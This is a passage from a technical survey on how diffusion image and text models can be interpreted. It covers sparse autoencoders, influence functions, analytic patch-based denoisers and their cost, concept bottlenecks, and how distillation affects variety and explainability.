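In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two models that generate text by filling in masked words, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They tried training on the activations at masked positions and, separately, on those at visible positions.

One way to test an SAE is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts the hidden words. In an ordinary language model this makes the predictions worse, as expected, since the reconstruction loses some information. In the early layers of the diffusion models, with few features active, it made the predictions slightly better, and it is not clear why.

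Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations, which for the diffusion model, Dream, was done at each of 30 denoising steps. Wang and colleagues scored it by how strongly the concept appeared, with a penalty for less fluent text. At the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen scored −0.02. In the middle of the network, Qwen was slightly ahead, 0.14 to 0.11. Dream and Qwen are different networks, and Dream gets many more interventions, so the comparison doesn't show whether diffusion models have more usable features or only more chances to act on them.

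They also tracked features while Dream solved grade-school maths problems, filling in its words in three different orders. Dream solved 8% of the problems in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of confidence, when it filled in the words it was most confident about first. In the two confidence-based orders, the features at still-masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while the features in deep layers kept changing after a word was fixed. In random order, little changed. With only three orders compared, the pattern is worth following up but doesn't yet explain why confidence helps.

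*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares whole layers instead of features, measuring how much the direction of the activations changes from each layer to the next. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, the direction hardly changes over the first 13 or so layers, and the similarity between neighbouring layers stays above 0.95. Qwen has no such plateau. Neither does Dream, although it is a diffusion model. Its developers started from Qwen's weights, and its profile closely follows Qwen's.

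They then skipped the most redundant layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on the maths problems with 6 of its 32 layers skipped. Qwen kept 82% with 2 of its 28 layers skipped and 42% with 4 skipped.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the diffusion objective produces the redundancy. The Dream result shows that training history has a lasting effect on a model's internals. But LLaDA was the only model of this size they could test that was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and it also differs from Qwen in its data and design. The redundancy doesn't explain the odd effect of inserting an SAE, because Wang and colleagues saw that effect in Dream, which lacks the plateau.

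### Tracing an output to its training images

Studying a network's features and layers can show how it works, but not which training images made it work that way. An image's influence on an output can be defined precisely as how that output would change if the image had not been in the training set.

The weights that the optimal denoiser gives to training examples at one step don't measure how much each example affected the final picture. This can be shown exactly with two data points, +1 and −1. When a deterministic sampler starts from x = 8 at σ = 10, the examples have weights of 0.54 and 0.46 in the first evaluation, so both seem responsible for the output. At σ = 0.3, +1 has all the weight. If −1 is removed and the sampler is run again, the sample still ends at +1, so −1 made no difference to the result despite its initial weight.

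A trained network has no such weights. The direct method is to remove the image, retrain and compare, but nobody can do that for every image in a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Let g_i be the gradient of the training loss on image i with respect to the network's weights θ. It points the way that loss rises fastest, so training on the image pushes θ in the opposite direction. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all N images, which describes how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. Without image i, the minimum moves to about

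θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ g_i

and the effect on any output follows by multiplying this shift by the output's gradient with respect to θ.

The smallest possible network has one parameter, θ, and outputs θ whatever the input. If it is trained with the loss ½(θ − y)² on the data 1, 1, 1 and −1, the best θ is the mean, 0.5. The gradient for −1 is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing −1 raises θ by 1.5/4 = 0.375. Removing it actually raises θ by 0.5, to 1. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it gets better as the dataset grows. It is rougher in a real network, because training seldom ends at an exact minimum and H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate H.

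Diffusion adds computation in two places, one of which is the training side. The loss on an image is an average over all noise levels and all draws of the noise, so estimating g_i takes many runs of the network, forwards and backwards, for each image. With ten draws per image, a dataset of a million images takes ten million runs. Estimating g_i separately at each of 50 noise levels, with ten draws at each, takes 500 million, as many as training for 500 passes through the data.

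The other is the output side, where the final picture depends on θ through every network evaluation in the run. Computing its exact gradient requires backpropagating through all of them, 50 for a 50-step sampler or 100 with guidance, and either storing the intermediate results or recomputing them.

In 2023, Kristian Georgiev and others avoided the long chain by attributing one step at a time. A random sampler can still reach many pictures from a given intermediate state, and they measured which training images most affect that set of possible pictures. Early in the run, these images affect choices that are still open, and later they affect details. The method compresses gradients to short lists of numbers to keep storage manageable, and they applied it to models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Attributions predict what removing training images would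 do, so they also removed the highest-ranked images and retrained the models to check. This is the most convincing test of an attribution available, but it is practical only for models small enough to retrain.

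## Can a diffusion model be built so that people can read it, and at what cost?

An analytic denoiser is an explicit formula over the training data, so its attributions are much easier to check than those of a trained network. Anyone can delete a training image and rerun the sampler from the same noise, without retraining.

The optimal denoiser is such a formula, but it only copies its training images, so researchers have looked for formulas that also produce new images.

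### From whole images to patches

Kamb and Ganguli found such a formula by working out which denoiser has the smallest training penalty under two limits of convolutional networks. These networks compute each output pixel from a window of nearby input pixels, and they apply the same weights at every position.

If each output pixel can depend only on its window, the derivation of the optimal denoiser goes through one pixel at a time. For a pixel q,

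D_q(x, σ) = the sum over training images of w_i(q) · y_i(q)

where y_i(q) is that pixel in training image i, and w_i(q) is proportional to

exp(−‖window of x around q − window of y_i around q‖² / 2σ²)

The weights still sum to one, but each pixel now has its own set, so one corner of the picture can follow one training image while the opposite corner follows another.

Because the denoiser uses the same weights everywhere, shifting the input shifts the output, a property called equivariance. The denoiser then has no information about where a pixel is in the picture, so the sum runs over the windows at every position in every training image. The output is the weighted average of their centre pixels, and a patch of fur from the bottom of one photograph can turn up at the top of a new picture.

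Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a dataset of two images, one all white and one all black. Call white +1 and black −1. Multiplying out the squares, as for the two-point dataset, gives

D_q(x, σ) = tanh(S_q / σ²)

where S_q is the sum of the noisy values in the window around q. Take a row of six pixels with noisy values 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, −0.7, −0.2 and −1.1, at σ = 1. If the window is the whole row, the sum is 0 and every pixel gets the output 0. With windows of three pixels, the second pixel has a sum of 2.0 and an output of 0.96, while the fifth has a sum of −2.0 and an output of −0.96. The left half is turning white and the right half black, although no training image contains both colours.

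Kamb and Ganguli also prove that, if the sampler converges as the noise vanishes, every pixel in the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the window around it. They call these pictures patch mosaics. In the black-and-white example, each pixel has the majority colour of its window. For a ring of 32 pixels with three-pixel windows, 4,870,846 patterns meet that condition, whereas the optimal denoiser can produce only two.

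### How well the mosaics match trained networks

The theory doesn't predict the size of the window, so Kamb and Ganguli fit it to a trained network. At each noise level, they compare the network's output with the formula's output for many window sizes and keep the size that fits best. The windows shrink from a large part of the image at high noise to 3 by 3 pixels in the last steps. Using the formula therefore still requires training a network first.

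They then started the formula and the network from the same noise and scored how well the two pictures agreed pixel by pixel, with 1 as a perfect match. The table gives the median score over 100 pictures for two kinds of convolutional network, next to the optimal denoiser's score.

| Dataset | Small ResNet: patch formula | Small ResNet: optimal denoiser | U-Net: patch formula | U-Net: optimal denoiser |
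|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST clothes | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A formula that can only copy training images scores between 0.41 and 0.80, so the patch formula's lead at 0.95 is smaller than it first appears, though still large. The networks were small, and the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels. Kamb and Ganguli left out normalisation layers, which would have let distant pixels affect each other.

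For the U-Net on faces, the version of the formula that matched best takes patches only from the same position in each training image. Eyes and mouths are always in similar places in that dataset, and the U-Net can use the whole image, including its edges, to determine each pixel's position.

The formula also reproduces a well-known fault. Like the networks, it drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the late steps the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture forms without information about how many legs the rest already has.

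Attention breaks the locality assumption because it lets every part of the image affect every other. Kamb and Ganguli tested a publicly available U-Net with attention on CIFAR-10, using the window sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. The formula's median score was 0.77, against 0.48 for the optimal denoiser. Many of the network's pictures looked like the mosaic with a recognisable object cut out of it and a smoother background. The formula doesn't explain these differences, and the large image generators are now transformers, which use attention in every block.

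### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small windows to the design of convolutional networks, as do Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. Niedoba and colleagues combined many local denoisers into one that resembles a network. Their windows can take any compact shape, which they measured from a trained U-Net.

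Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the windows come from the images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and a distant pixel is unrelated to both. The best linear estimate of one clean pixel from the noisy ones is

- at σ = 1: 0.37 × its own noisy value + 0.28 × its neighbour's
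- at σ = 0.1: 0.95 × its own noisy value + 0.04 × its neighbour's

The distant pixel gets no weight in either case. The window is small and shrinks as the noise falls, and no network is involved.

The general version is the Wiener filter, which dates from the 1940s. It splits the noisy image into the directions along which the data vary and keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of each, where λ² is the variance of the data in that direction. In photographs, the directions with the most variance are broad patterns of light and dark, so the filter preserves these even when the noise is heavy.

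Lukoianov and colleagues compared the filter with trained networks by measuring how much each input pixel affects an output pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar windows of influential input pixels, and both resembled the filter's, although attention lets the transformer use the whole image. On centred faces, the input pixels that affected an output pixel near one eye formed a pattern that followed the face.

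Their strongest evidence comes from adding a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image and training a new U-Net. The network's windows took on the shape of the W at the noise levels the theory predicted. If the letter covers 100 pixels and changes each by at most 0.1, the Wiener filter keeps 57% of it at σ = 0.5, even though the noise is five times the largest change to any pixel. The letter remains detectable because its pixels change together.

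The experiment shows that a convolutional U-Net will learn a window of almost any shape, depending on the training data. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because the optimal denoiser comes from the same data, and in Lukoianov and colleagues' plots its windows resemble the networks' only at high noise. The Wiener filter uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so something has to keep a trained network close to that rough summary of the data and away from the exact training images. Limited training is one possible cause, since Bonnaire and colleagues found that networks learn smooth functions long before they fit individual images.

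Architecture also matters when the data stay the same. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet, which computes each output pixel from a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels, generated less structured faces than their U-Net trained on the same dataset. When they joined opposite edges of the image, leaving no border to indicate position, the ResNet's MNIST samples looked more like texture than digits. The data probably determine most of the window's shape, while the architecture limits its size and how much information about position is available at each pixel.

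### Why the same formula scores 0.95 in one paper and 0.41 in another

Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the fitted square windows with masks calculated from the Wiener filter, so their formula needs no trained network. They then compared several formulas with a U-Net without attention. To judge how close a match they could realistically expect, they used a second U-Net trained from a different random start.

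| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.303 | 0.831 | 0.402 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.303 on CIFAR-10 here, lower than a linear filter. It scored 0.411 in *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), but 0.90 and 0.95 in the original paper.

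All three papers call the score r², but they don't seem to measure the same thing. Kamb and Ganguli label theirs a correlation, which suggests the squared correlation between the two sets of pixels. The other two use the coefficient of determination, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the network's pixels. If the network's pixels are −1, −1, 1, 1 and the formula's are 0, 0, 1, 1, the squared correlation is 1 and the coefficient of determination is 0.5. The coefficient of determination can also be negative, as it is for the optimal denoiser.

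That difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When two pictures have the same brightness and contrast, a squared correlation of 0.90 gives a coefficient of determination of about 0.90 too, so the formula's pictures would have to be badly off in brightness or contrast to account for most of it. Kamb and Ganguli's use of medians, where the others report means, can't explain the gap either. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation in Lukoianov and colleagues' test was 0.126, so their median was at most 0.43.

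The remaining differences are in the networks and the sampling. Kamb and Ganguli ran the formula for 20 steps and the network for 150, because the network matched the formula better with 150 steps than with 20. The later papers used 10 steps for both. Kamb and Ganguli also gave the CIFAR-10 network and the formula the class of each image, which narrows what either can generate. This effect is probably modest, since supplying the class on ImageNet raised the scores of Shang and colleagues' own method by 0.03 to 0.07.

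The networks are probably the main cause. The original score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.77 as the network moves further from the formula's assumptions. Lukoianov and colleagues used a larger U-Net of the standard DDPM design, which normally includes the normalisation layers that Kamb and Ganguli left out. In Shang and colleagues' tests, the formula's CIFAR-10 score also depended on the network used for comparison. It was 0.411 with one network, and 0.350 and 0.392 with two networks from Karras and colleagues. None of these papers tested the original small networks under the newer conditions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

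Small differences between these scores mean little. In Lukoianov and colleagues' paper, the Wiener filter scores 0.408 on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison and 0.674 in an appendix that uses 16 samples.

### What a formula costs to run

An analytic denoiser uses the training set in place of learned weights, and the sampler reads all of it at every step. ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels has about 1.28 million images of 12,288 numbers each, or nearly 16 billion numbers. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also compares each pixel's window with the windows at every position in the training images, which on CIFAR-10 means 51 million patches for each of 1,024 pixels. Neogi and Iqbal give the sum over all training patches as their reason for seeking a theory with only a few parameters.

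Lukoianov and colleagues timed ten sampling steps on CIFAR-10. The trained network took 0.57 seconds, their formula took 21 seconds, and Kamb and Ganguli's formula took 44 seconds. Nobody had optimised the code for speed. The Wiener filter took 0.11 seconds, because it needs only a matrix calculated in advance.

Shang and colleagues' method, GoldDiff, cuts the computation by leaving out training images that would get almost no weight. How many it can leave out depends on the noise, because the weights are more even at high noise. Shang and colleagues prove that keeping only the k nearest of N images changes the output by at most

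2R · (N − k) · exp(−Δ)

where R is the length of the longest training image, as a list of numbers, and Δ is the difference between the softmax exponents of the nearest image and the first one left out. With a million images left out, Δ has to be about 14 just to cancel the factor N − k. At low noise it easily gets that large, but at high noise it is close to zero.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this. At high noise, a random 10 or 100 images gave poor results, and with 10 the output was a blur of a few training images superimposed. A random 1,000 did about as well as all 50,000, because the output there is close to an average over the whole dataset. At low noise only a few images matter, but leaving out the nearest one ruins the result. GoldDiff therefore searches more carefully as the noise falls and keeps fewer images:

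1. Shrink the noisy image and all the training images to a quarter of their width and height, and measure the distances between the small versions.
2. Keep the nearest candidates, a tenth of the dataset at high noise and a quarter at low noise.
3. Measure the exact distances to the candidates.
4. Keep the nearest of these, a tenth of the dataset at high noise and a twentieth at low noise.
5. Apply an analytic denoiser, usually Lukoianov and colleagues', to the images that are left.

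The table compares this with running Lukoianov and colleagues' formula over the whole dataset, for ten sampling steps. The last two columns give the agreement with a trained network.

| Images | Seconds per step, all images | Seconds per step, GoldDiff | r², all images | r², GoldDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 2.80 | 0.087 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64×64 | 6.04 | 0.349 | 0.802 | 0.836 |
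| AFHQ animals, 64×64 | 24.9 | 0.351 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet, 64×64, no class given | 110.8 | 2.61 | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| ImageNet, 64×64, class given | 0.451 | 0.100 | 0.467 | 0.490 |

The time falls from about three hours to just over four minutes for an ImageNet picture with 100 steps and no class label. FLUX.2-dev takes about a second per step, on different hardware, for a picture with 256 times as many pixels.

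Shang and colleagues describe GoldDiff as separating the computation from the size of the dataset, but with their settings the computation still grows in proportion to that size. Step 1 reads every training image, and the later steps keep fixed fractions of the dataset. Even at the lowest noise, the output for an ImageNet picture is an average over 64,000 images. Keeping only these fractions accounts for a 10- to 20-fold speed-up in applying the formula, so the 71-fold gain on AFHQ must come partly from something else, perhaps from how the data move through the GPU's memory.

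GoldDiff agrees with the networks slightly better than the full formula it approximates does. Shang and colleagues trace this to Lukoianov and colleagues' softmax, which averages over batches of training images and so blurs the output. When they removed the averaging and ran the formula exactly over the whole dataset, the pictures became collages. Samples of the tench, a fish, included human hands taken from the training photographs. With the class given, the exact formula's r² dropped from 0.473 at 10 steps to 0.411 at 100. Some of these formulas' agreement with trained networks therefore comes from approximations in the sampling and the arithmetic.

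On ImageNet without classes, GoldDiff's r² is 0.458 at 10 steps and 0.509 at 100, so about half of the pixel variation in the network's picture remains unexplained. The weights account exactly for the picture the formula produces, but they are much weaker evidence about why the network produced its own. Lukoianov and colleagues' formula also stays closer to the training data than networks do. On CIFAR-10, the average squared difference between the formula's samples and the nearest training image was 0.040, compared with 0.079 for a trained network.

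A simple formula can also make a trained network cheaper to sample. If the denoiser is a Wiener filter, the sampling equation has an exact solution. Along a direction in which the data have variance λ², going from noise level σ to σ_new multiplies the sample by

√((λ² + σ_new²) / (λ² + σ²))

If the denoiser is a linear filter, one matrix multiplication can replace any number of sampling steps. Trained networks behave almost like such a filter at high noise. Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, used this to skip the first 20 to 30% of the steps without losing quality. In a 50-step run, that saves 10 to 15 network evaluations, and the skipped part of the run is fully explained by the matrix multiplication that replaces it.

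### One picture as the whole dataset

An analytic denoiser is fast when its training data is a single picture. In *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) use one to generate new images with the same internal structure as a reference image, such as another arrangement of the same rocks. Earlier diffusion models for this task needed hours of training for each picture.

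Their method cuts the reference image into overlapping patches and uses them as the dataset. At each step it applies the optimal denoiser to every patch of the noisy image and blends the results. Patches of a single size reproduced the reference's texture but not its layout, so the method first generates a small, coarse image and uses it to guide the next larger one. The quality was similar to or better than that of the trained models. With fast attention code, a latent space and an approximate search for similar patches, the method produces a one-megapixel image in a second.

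Copying makes the optimal denoiser useless for a large dataset, but it is harmless here because the aim is to reuse the patches of one picture. The search is also small, since a one-megapixel picture has about a million patches, compared with about 5.2 billion in ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, counting a patch at every position.

The main obstacle to using the method on a large dataset is the layout. Qiu and colleagues can take it from the one reference image, but a general image generator has to invent a plausible layout each time. Small patches don't contain a layout, and windows that cover the whole picture lead to copying again. On CIFAR-10, the windows that Lukoianov and colleagues fitted for Kamb and Ganguli's formula covered the full 32 by 32 pixels for the first three of ten steps. At the end they were only 3 by 3 pixels, and windows that small cause the extra trouser legs.

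### Networks with a readable layer

Another approach keeps the trained network but forces one of its layers, called a concept bottleneck, to represent concepts that people understand. Concept bottlenecks began with classifiers. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and others trained networks to predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then to choose a label from those predictions alone. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and others later added such a layer to image generators, including diffusion models.

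A diffusion model can be built so that the first part of its network estimates a probability for each named concept, such as "smiling", from the noisy image. The rest of the network produces the denoised image from those probabilities and a set of unnamed numbers. Training combines the usual denoising penalty with a penalty for wrong concept predictions and another that discourages the unnamed numbers from duplicating the named concepts. A user can change the picture by overwriting a concept's probability during sampling.

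The layer includes unnamed numbers because the named ones can't carry enough information. Each CelebA face has 40 yes-or-no labels, while a 64 by 64 pixel image of it has 12,288 numbers. A denoiser limited to the labels would output the average of all faces with the same 40 answers, even when the input had almost no noise left. A wide unnamed channel avoids this loss, but then more of the picture comes from numbers without names. In a U-Net, the shortcuts can also carry detail past the layer.

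Ismail and others reported that changing concepts in this layer steered images better than other methods did, in some cases ten times better. This shows that the concepts affect the image, but not how much of it they determine or how the layer affects image quality. To measure the effect on quality, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the layer and compare the images. Lukoianov and colleagues did this for a different restriction. Removing attention from their U-Net, which brings it closer to what the patch formulas assume, worsened FID from 4.12 to 6.04, though they considered the images visually similar.

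The penalty on duplication doesn't guarantee that the model uses the named concepts. Suppose an unnamed number is +1 or −1 for smiling faces and +2 or −2 for the others, with both signs equally likely. Its correlation with smiling is zero, but its size still shows whether the face is smiling, so the rest of the network could ignore the named concept. Studies of classifiers found a similar problem, called leakage, in which the concept scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named for. Two good tests are overwriting "smiling" to check that the smile changes, and scrambling the unnamed numbers to see whether the smile survives.

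Noise makes the concepts harder to read. In the early steps, an accurate concept layer would output a value close to the average rate of smiling, just as the preview shows an average picture. The value becomes informative only once the sampler has begun to determine whether the face is smiling, so a single value means little unless the noise level is also known.

Prototype networks explain an output by its similarity to learned examples. Chaofan Chen and others introduced them for classifiers in 2019, and in 2025 Nina Weng and others built Patronus, a diffusion model based on the same idea. It learns a set of prototypes without labels, scores how strongly each is present in an image, and gives the scores to the denoiser as an extra input. People can look at what each prototype represents and change its score to edit an image.

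These prototypes have no names, so a person still has to interpret them, and images that are similar inside a network can look different to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and others showed in 2021 that changes people hardly notice, such as JPEG compression, could alter which prototypes a classifier matched to an image. The scores also feed into an ordinary denoising network, which can use them in ways that nobody can read. The output of a patch formula, by contrast, is exactly the weighted average of the patches it lists.

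## Does shortening the sampling make a model harder to explain?

Researchers learned much of what they know about image generators by intervening partway through sampling. Li and Chen returned finished pictures to an intermediate noise level to find out when each property settled. Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through a run, and Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits work only in the middle of a run. None of these experiments is possible on a one-step model, which turns noise into a picture in a single run of the network. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proposes adjusting the starting noise of few-step models, partly because a short run offers few opportunities to intervene.

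With the two-point dataset, a random sampler responds most to a small change made at a noise level of about σ = 1.2. The perfect one-step generator, sign(x), has no such noise level, and a researcher can change only its starting value without altering its internals.

Reducing sampling to one step might make a model harder to explain, but this concern involves three separate claims. Fewer steps may hide the process that leads to a picture, and they may change what the network represents. They may also reduce the computation needed to analyse the network, which would be an advantage.

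### Analysing one step takes less work

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of the image generator SDXL that needs one to four steps and no guidance. Of the eleven transformer blocks in its U-Net that take in the prompt, they chose the four that affected the picture most: one on the way down to the bottleneck, one at the bottleneck, and two on the way back up. They generated one-step images from 1.5 million prompts and recorded what each block added at every position of a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million lists of 1,280 numbers per block. Each SAE had 5,120 features, and the best SAEs used 160 at a time.

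At 16 bits per number, the recordings for one block take up about a terabyte. Recording SDXL itself, with 20 steps and two guidance passes per step, would take 40 network runs per image. SDXL's blocks also cover four times as many positions, so the recordings would be 160 times larger. Researchers could keep a small sample, but they would have to choose which steps to sample.

Sampling in a single step also removes other difficulties. One dictionary of features is enough, since there is only one noise level. A change to one block affects the picture through the remaining blocks, without 49 later runs that might erase or magnify it. Computing how the weights affect a picture takes backpropagation through one run instead of 50 or 100. Tracing the picture to training photographs doesn't get easier in the same way, because a distilled model learned partly from its teacher, so the teacher's training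 photographs have to be considered too.

Guidance also complicates edits. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature to both of SDXL's guidance passes made the two effects work against each other, so they added it to the pass with the prompt and subtracted it from the other. If the feature changes a pass's output by f and the guidance strength is 7, adding it to both passes changes the guided output by only f + 7(f − f) = f. Adding it to the pass with the prompt and subtracting it from the other changes the guided output by −f + 7(f + f) = 13f. SDXL Turbo doesn't have this problem because it has only one pass.

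To test whether the features affect pictures, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark that moves features from one image to another while the model generates it:

1. Generate two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny.
2. Use segmentation software to outline the pig and the bunny.
3. Rank the features by their share of the activity inside one outline minus their share inside the other.
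4. Generate the first image again, adding the top features of the second image and subtracting those of the first.

They did this for nine types of edit: changing an object, its content, pose, colour or material, adding or deleting an object, and changing the background or style. After checking the examples by hand, they kept 296. They ran SDXL Turbo with four steps and measured how well each result matched the second prompt and how much it differed from the original image.

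For the same amount of change to the image, SAE features gave a better match than individual neurons on every type of edit except deleting an object, which often failed because the object moved somewhere else. The features also outperformed a simpler method that transfers everything the blocks add inside the outlines, though Surkov and colleagues call that method highly effective. As they transferred more features, the SAE's results approached those of the simpler method. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that a person can transfer a few named parts of the difference instead of all of it.

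Of the two blocks on the way back up, one supplied most of the features for changing colour, material, background and style, and the other supplied most of those for changing objects and details. The block on the way down strongly affected composition when Surkov and colleagues edited images by hand, but to their surprise, the benchmark seldom selected its features. A likely reason is that the two images in each pair start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so they already share most of their composition.

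There is a strong case that shorter sampling reduces the compute needed to analyze a model. But the findings are about SDXL Turbo, and they help explain other models only if those models represent things in the same way.

### What a distilled model keeps

Surkov and colleagues took SAEs trained on one-step generation and ran them, without retraining, on four-step SDXL Turbo and the 20-step SDXL base model. The SAEs explained a high share of the variance throughout both runs. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps. Adding features to SDXL changed its images in the expected ways.

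An SAE can have high explained variance and still miss most of what matters, so a test that edits images is more convincing. Xu and colleagues ran such a test on a diffusion transformer. They trained SAEs on the one-step student SANA-Sprint and used them to steer both the student and its many-step teacher, SANA. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, steering with a single feature gave 79% of the reference method's improvement on the student and 82% on the teacher. They did not train SAEs on the teacher, so it is unclear whether those would have done better.

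Controls that people train on purpose also transfer to distilled models. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained small sets of extra weights on SDXL, each set adding one attribute or style, and attached them unchanged to four distilled versions of SDXL. The table shows how much each control raised the CLIP score for its concept, in per cent.

| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
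|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL base | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

The four students were trained with different methods, including consistency distillation, distribution matching and adversarial distillation. The average effect of the controls was 29.0 on the base model and between 25.3 and 29.8 on the students. Gandikota and Bau call the differences minor, which describes the averages better than the individual controls. The smile control, for example, had 2.4 times as much effect on Turbo as on Lightning. Controls trained on a student also worked on the base model, except in the case of LCM, where Gandikota and Bau had trouble training any controls.

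These results are easier to understand if distillation barely changes most of the weights. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Innate One-Step Generators*, tested an extreme version of this by turning a CIFAR-10 denoiser into a one-step generator using adversarial training alone. They did this once with all the weights free to change and once with most of the convolutional layers frozen. The convolutional layers hold 85.8% of the parameters. FID was 1.66 with all the weights free and 1.54 with those layers frozen. The training mostly changed the normalisation layers, which control how strongly each existing feature responds.

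Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that two models produce the same images. Zheng and Yang compared one-step and many-step generators, all trained with the adversarial loss. The generators had similar FIDs against real images, but the more steps a generator took, the further its images were from the one-step generator's. Zheng and Yang also found that freezing the convolutional layers hurt results under consistency distillation, which trains the student to follow the teacher's path. How much a student has to change therefore depends on the training method.

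Some evidence suggests that shortening the sampling does make a model harder to explain. In *One-Way Ticket*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) displayed activations from the decoder, the second half of the U-Net, for one-step and four-step students. The one-step activations mostly showed the structure of the picture, with little sign of what the objects were, while the four-step activations were richer. They suggest that this is why four-step students make better images, but their evidence is a figure, and they did not measure how much meaning the activations carry. Their observation also seems to conflict with work on SDXL Turbo by Surkov and colleagues, who found recognisable features for objects, materials and styles in decoder blocks during a single step. The two studies displayed different models in different ways, so both observations can be right.

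For distilled models, the evidence suggests that using fewer steps doesn't replace the network's concepts with new ones. This evidence doesn't cover flow maps and drifting models trained from scratch, which have no teacher to inherit concepts from.

### Where the variety disappears

Distillation changes how a model responds to its starting noise. Gandikota and Bau found where the change occurs by looking at each step's preview of the clean image. In distilled models, the preview after the first step already had the structure of the final picture, while the base model needed about 30% of its steps to get equally close.

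This comparison is biased towards the conclusion because distillation trains a student to output something like a finished picture at high noise, whereas an ordinary denoiser outputs an average there. Their next experiment, which ran the base model for the first step and the distilled model for the other three, is better evidence. The table gives results for SDXL and its DMD2 student. Variety is the average difference between pictures made from the same prompt, over five prompts with 100 pictures each.

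| Sampler | Steps | FID | Variety | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 12.74 | 0.337 | 9.22 |
| Distilled model | 4 | 15.52 | 0.264 | 0.64 |
| Base model for step 1, then distilled | 4 | 10.79 | 0.350 | 0.64 |

Skipping the distilled model's first step also improved FID, to 10.12, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well and had poorer fine detail than images whose first step came from the base model. This suggests that the distilled model's first step removes variety that its later steps would have kept.

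Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, ran the same test more carefully on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They replaced its first step with the teacher's steps over the same range of noise, keeping the starting noise and the other three steps the same. Their variety score, one minus the average similarity between pictures of the same prompt, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, with increases for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing later steps as well added little, and the first step accounted for 91% of the gain. The new score is higher than the teacher's 0.269, so the measure counts some variety that the teacher doesn't produce.

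They then repaired the student without using the teacher at sampling time. They added one fixed list of numbers to the output of each transformer block during the first step only. They trained these numbers to make that step land where the teacher's would, and kept the original weights frozen. The lists had 72,192 numbers in total, about 0.004% of the student's size. Variety rose to 0.294 and FID improved from 37.4 to 33.5, while two preference scores fell by about 1%. On a four-step version of FLUX.1-dev, variety rose by 48%.

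The added numbers are the same for every prompt and every starting noise, so they can't specify what the network should draw. The two-point dataset shows how a constant can still restore variety. Suppose a student computes sign(x + 20). With starting values of standard deviation 10, only about 2% of samples end at −1. Adding −20 inside the brackets gives back sign(x), and half of the samples end at each point. The student could already produce both outputs, and the constant only moved the boundary between them. Tang and colleagues' result suggests that the image model's frozen network had likewise kept the ability to respond differently to different noise.

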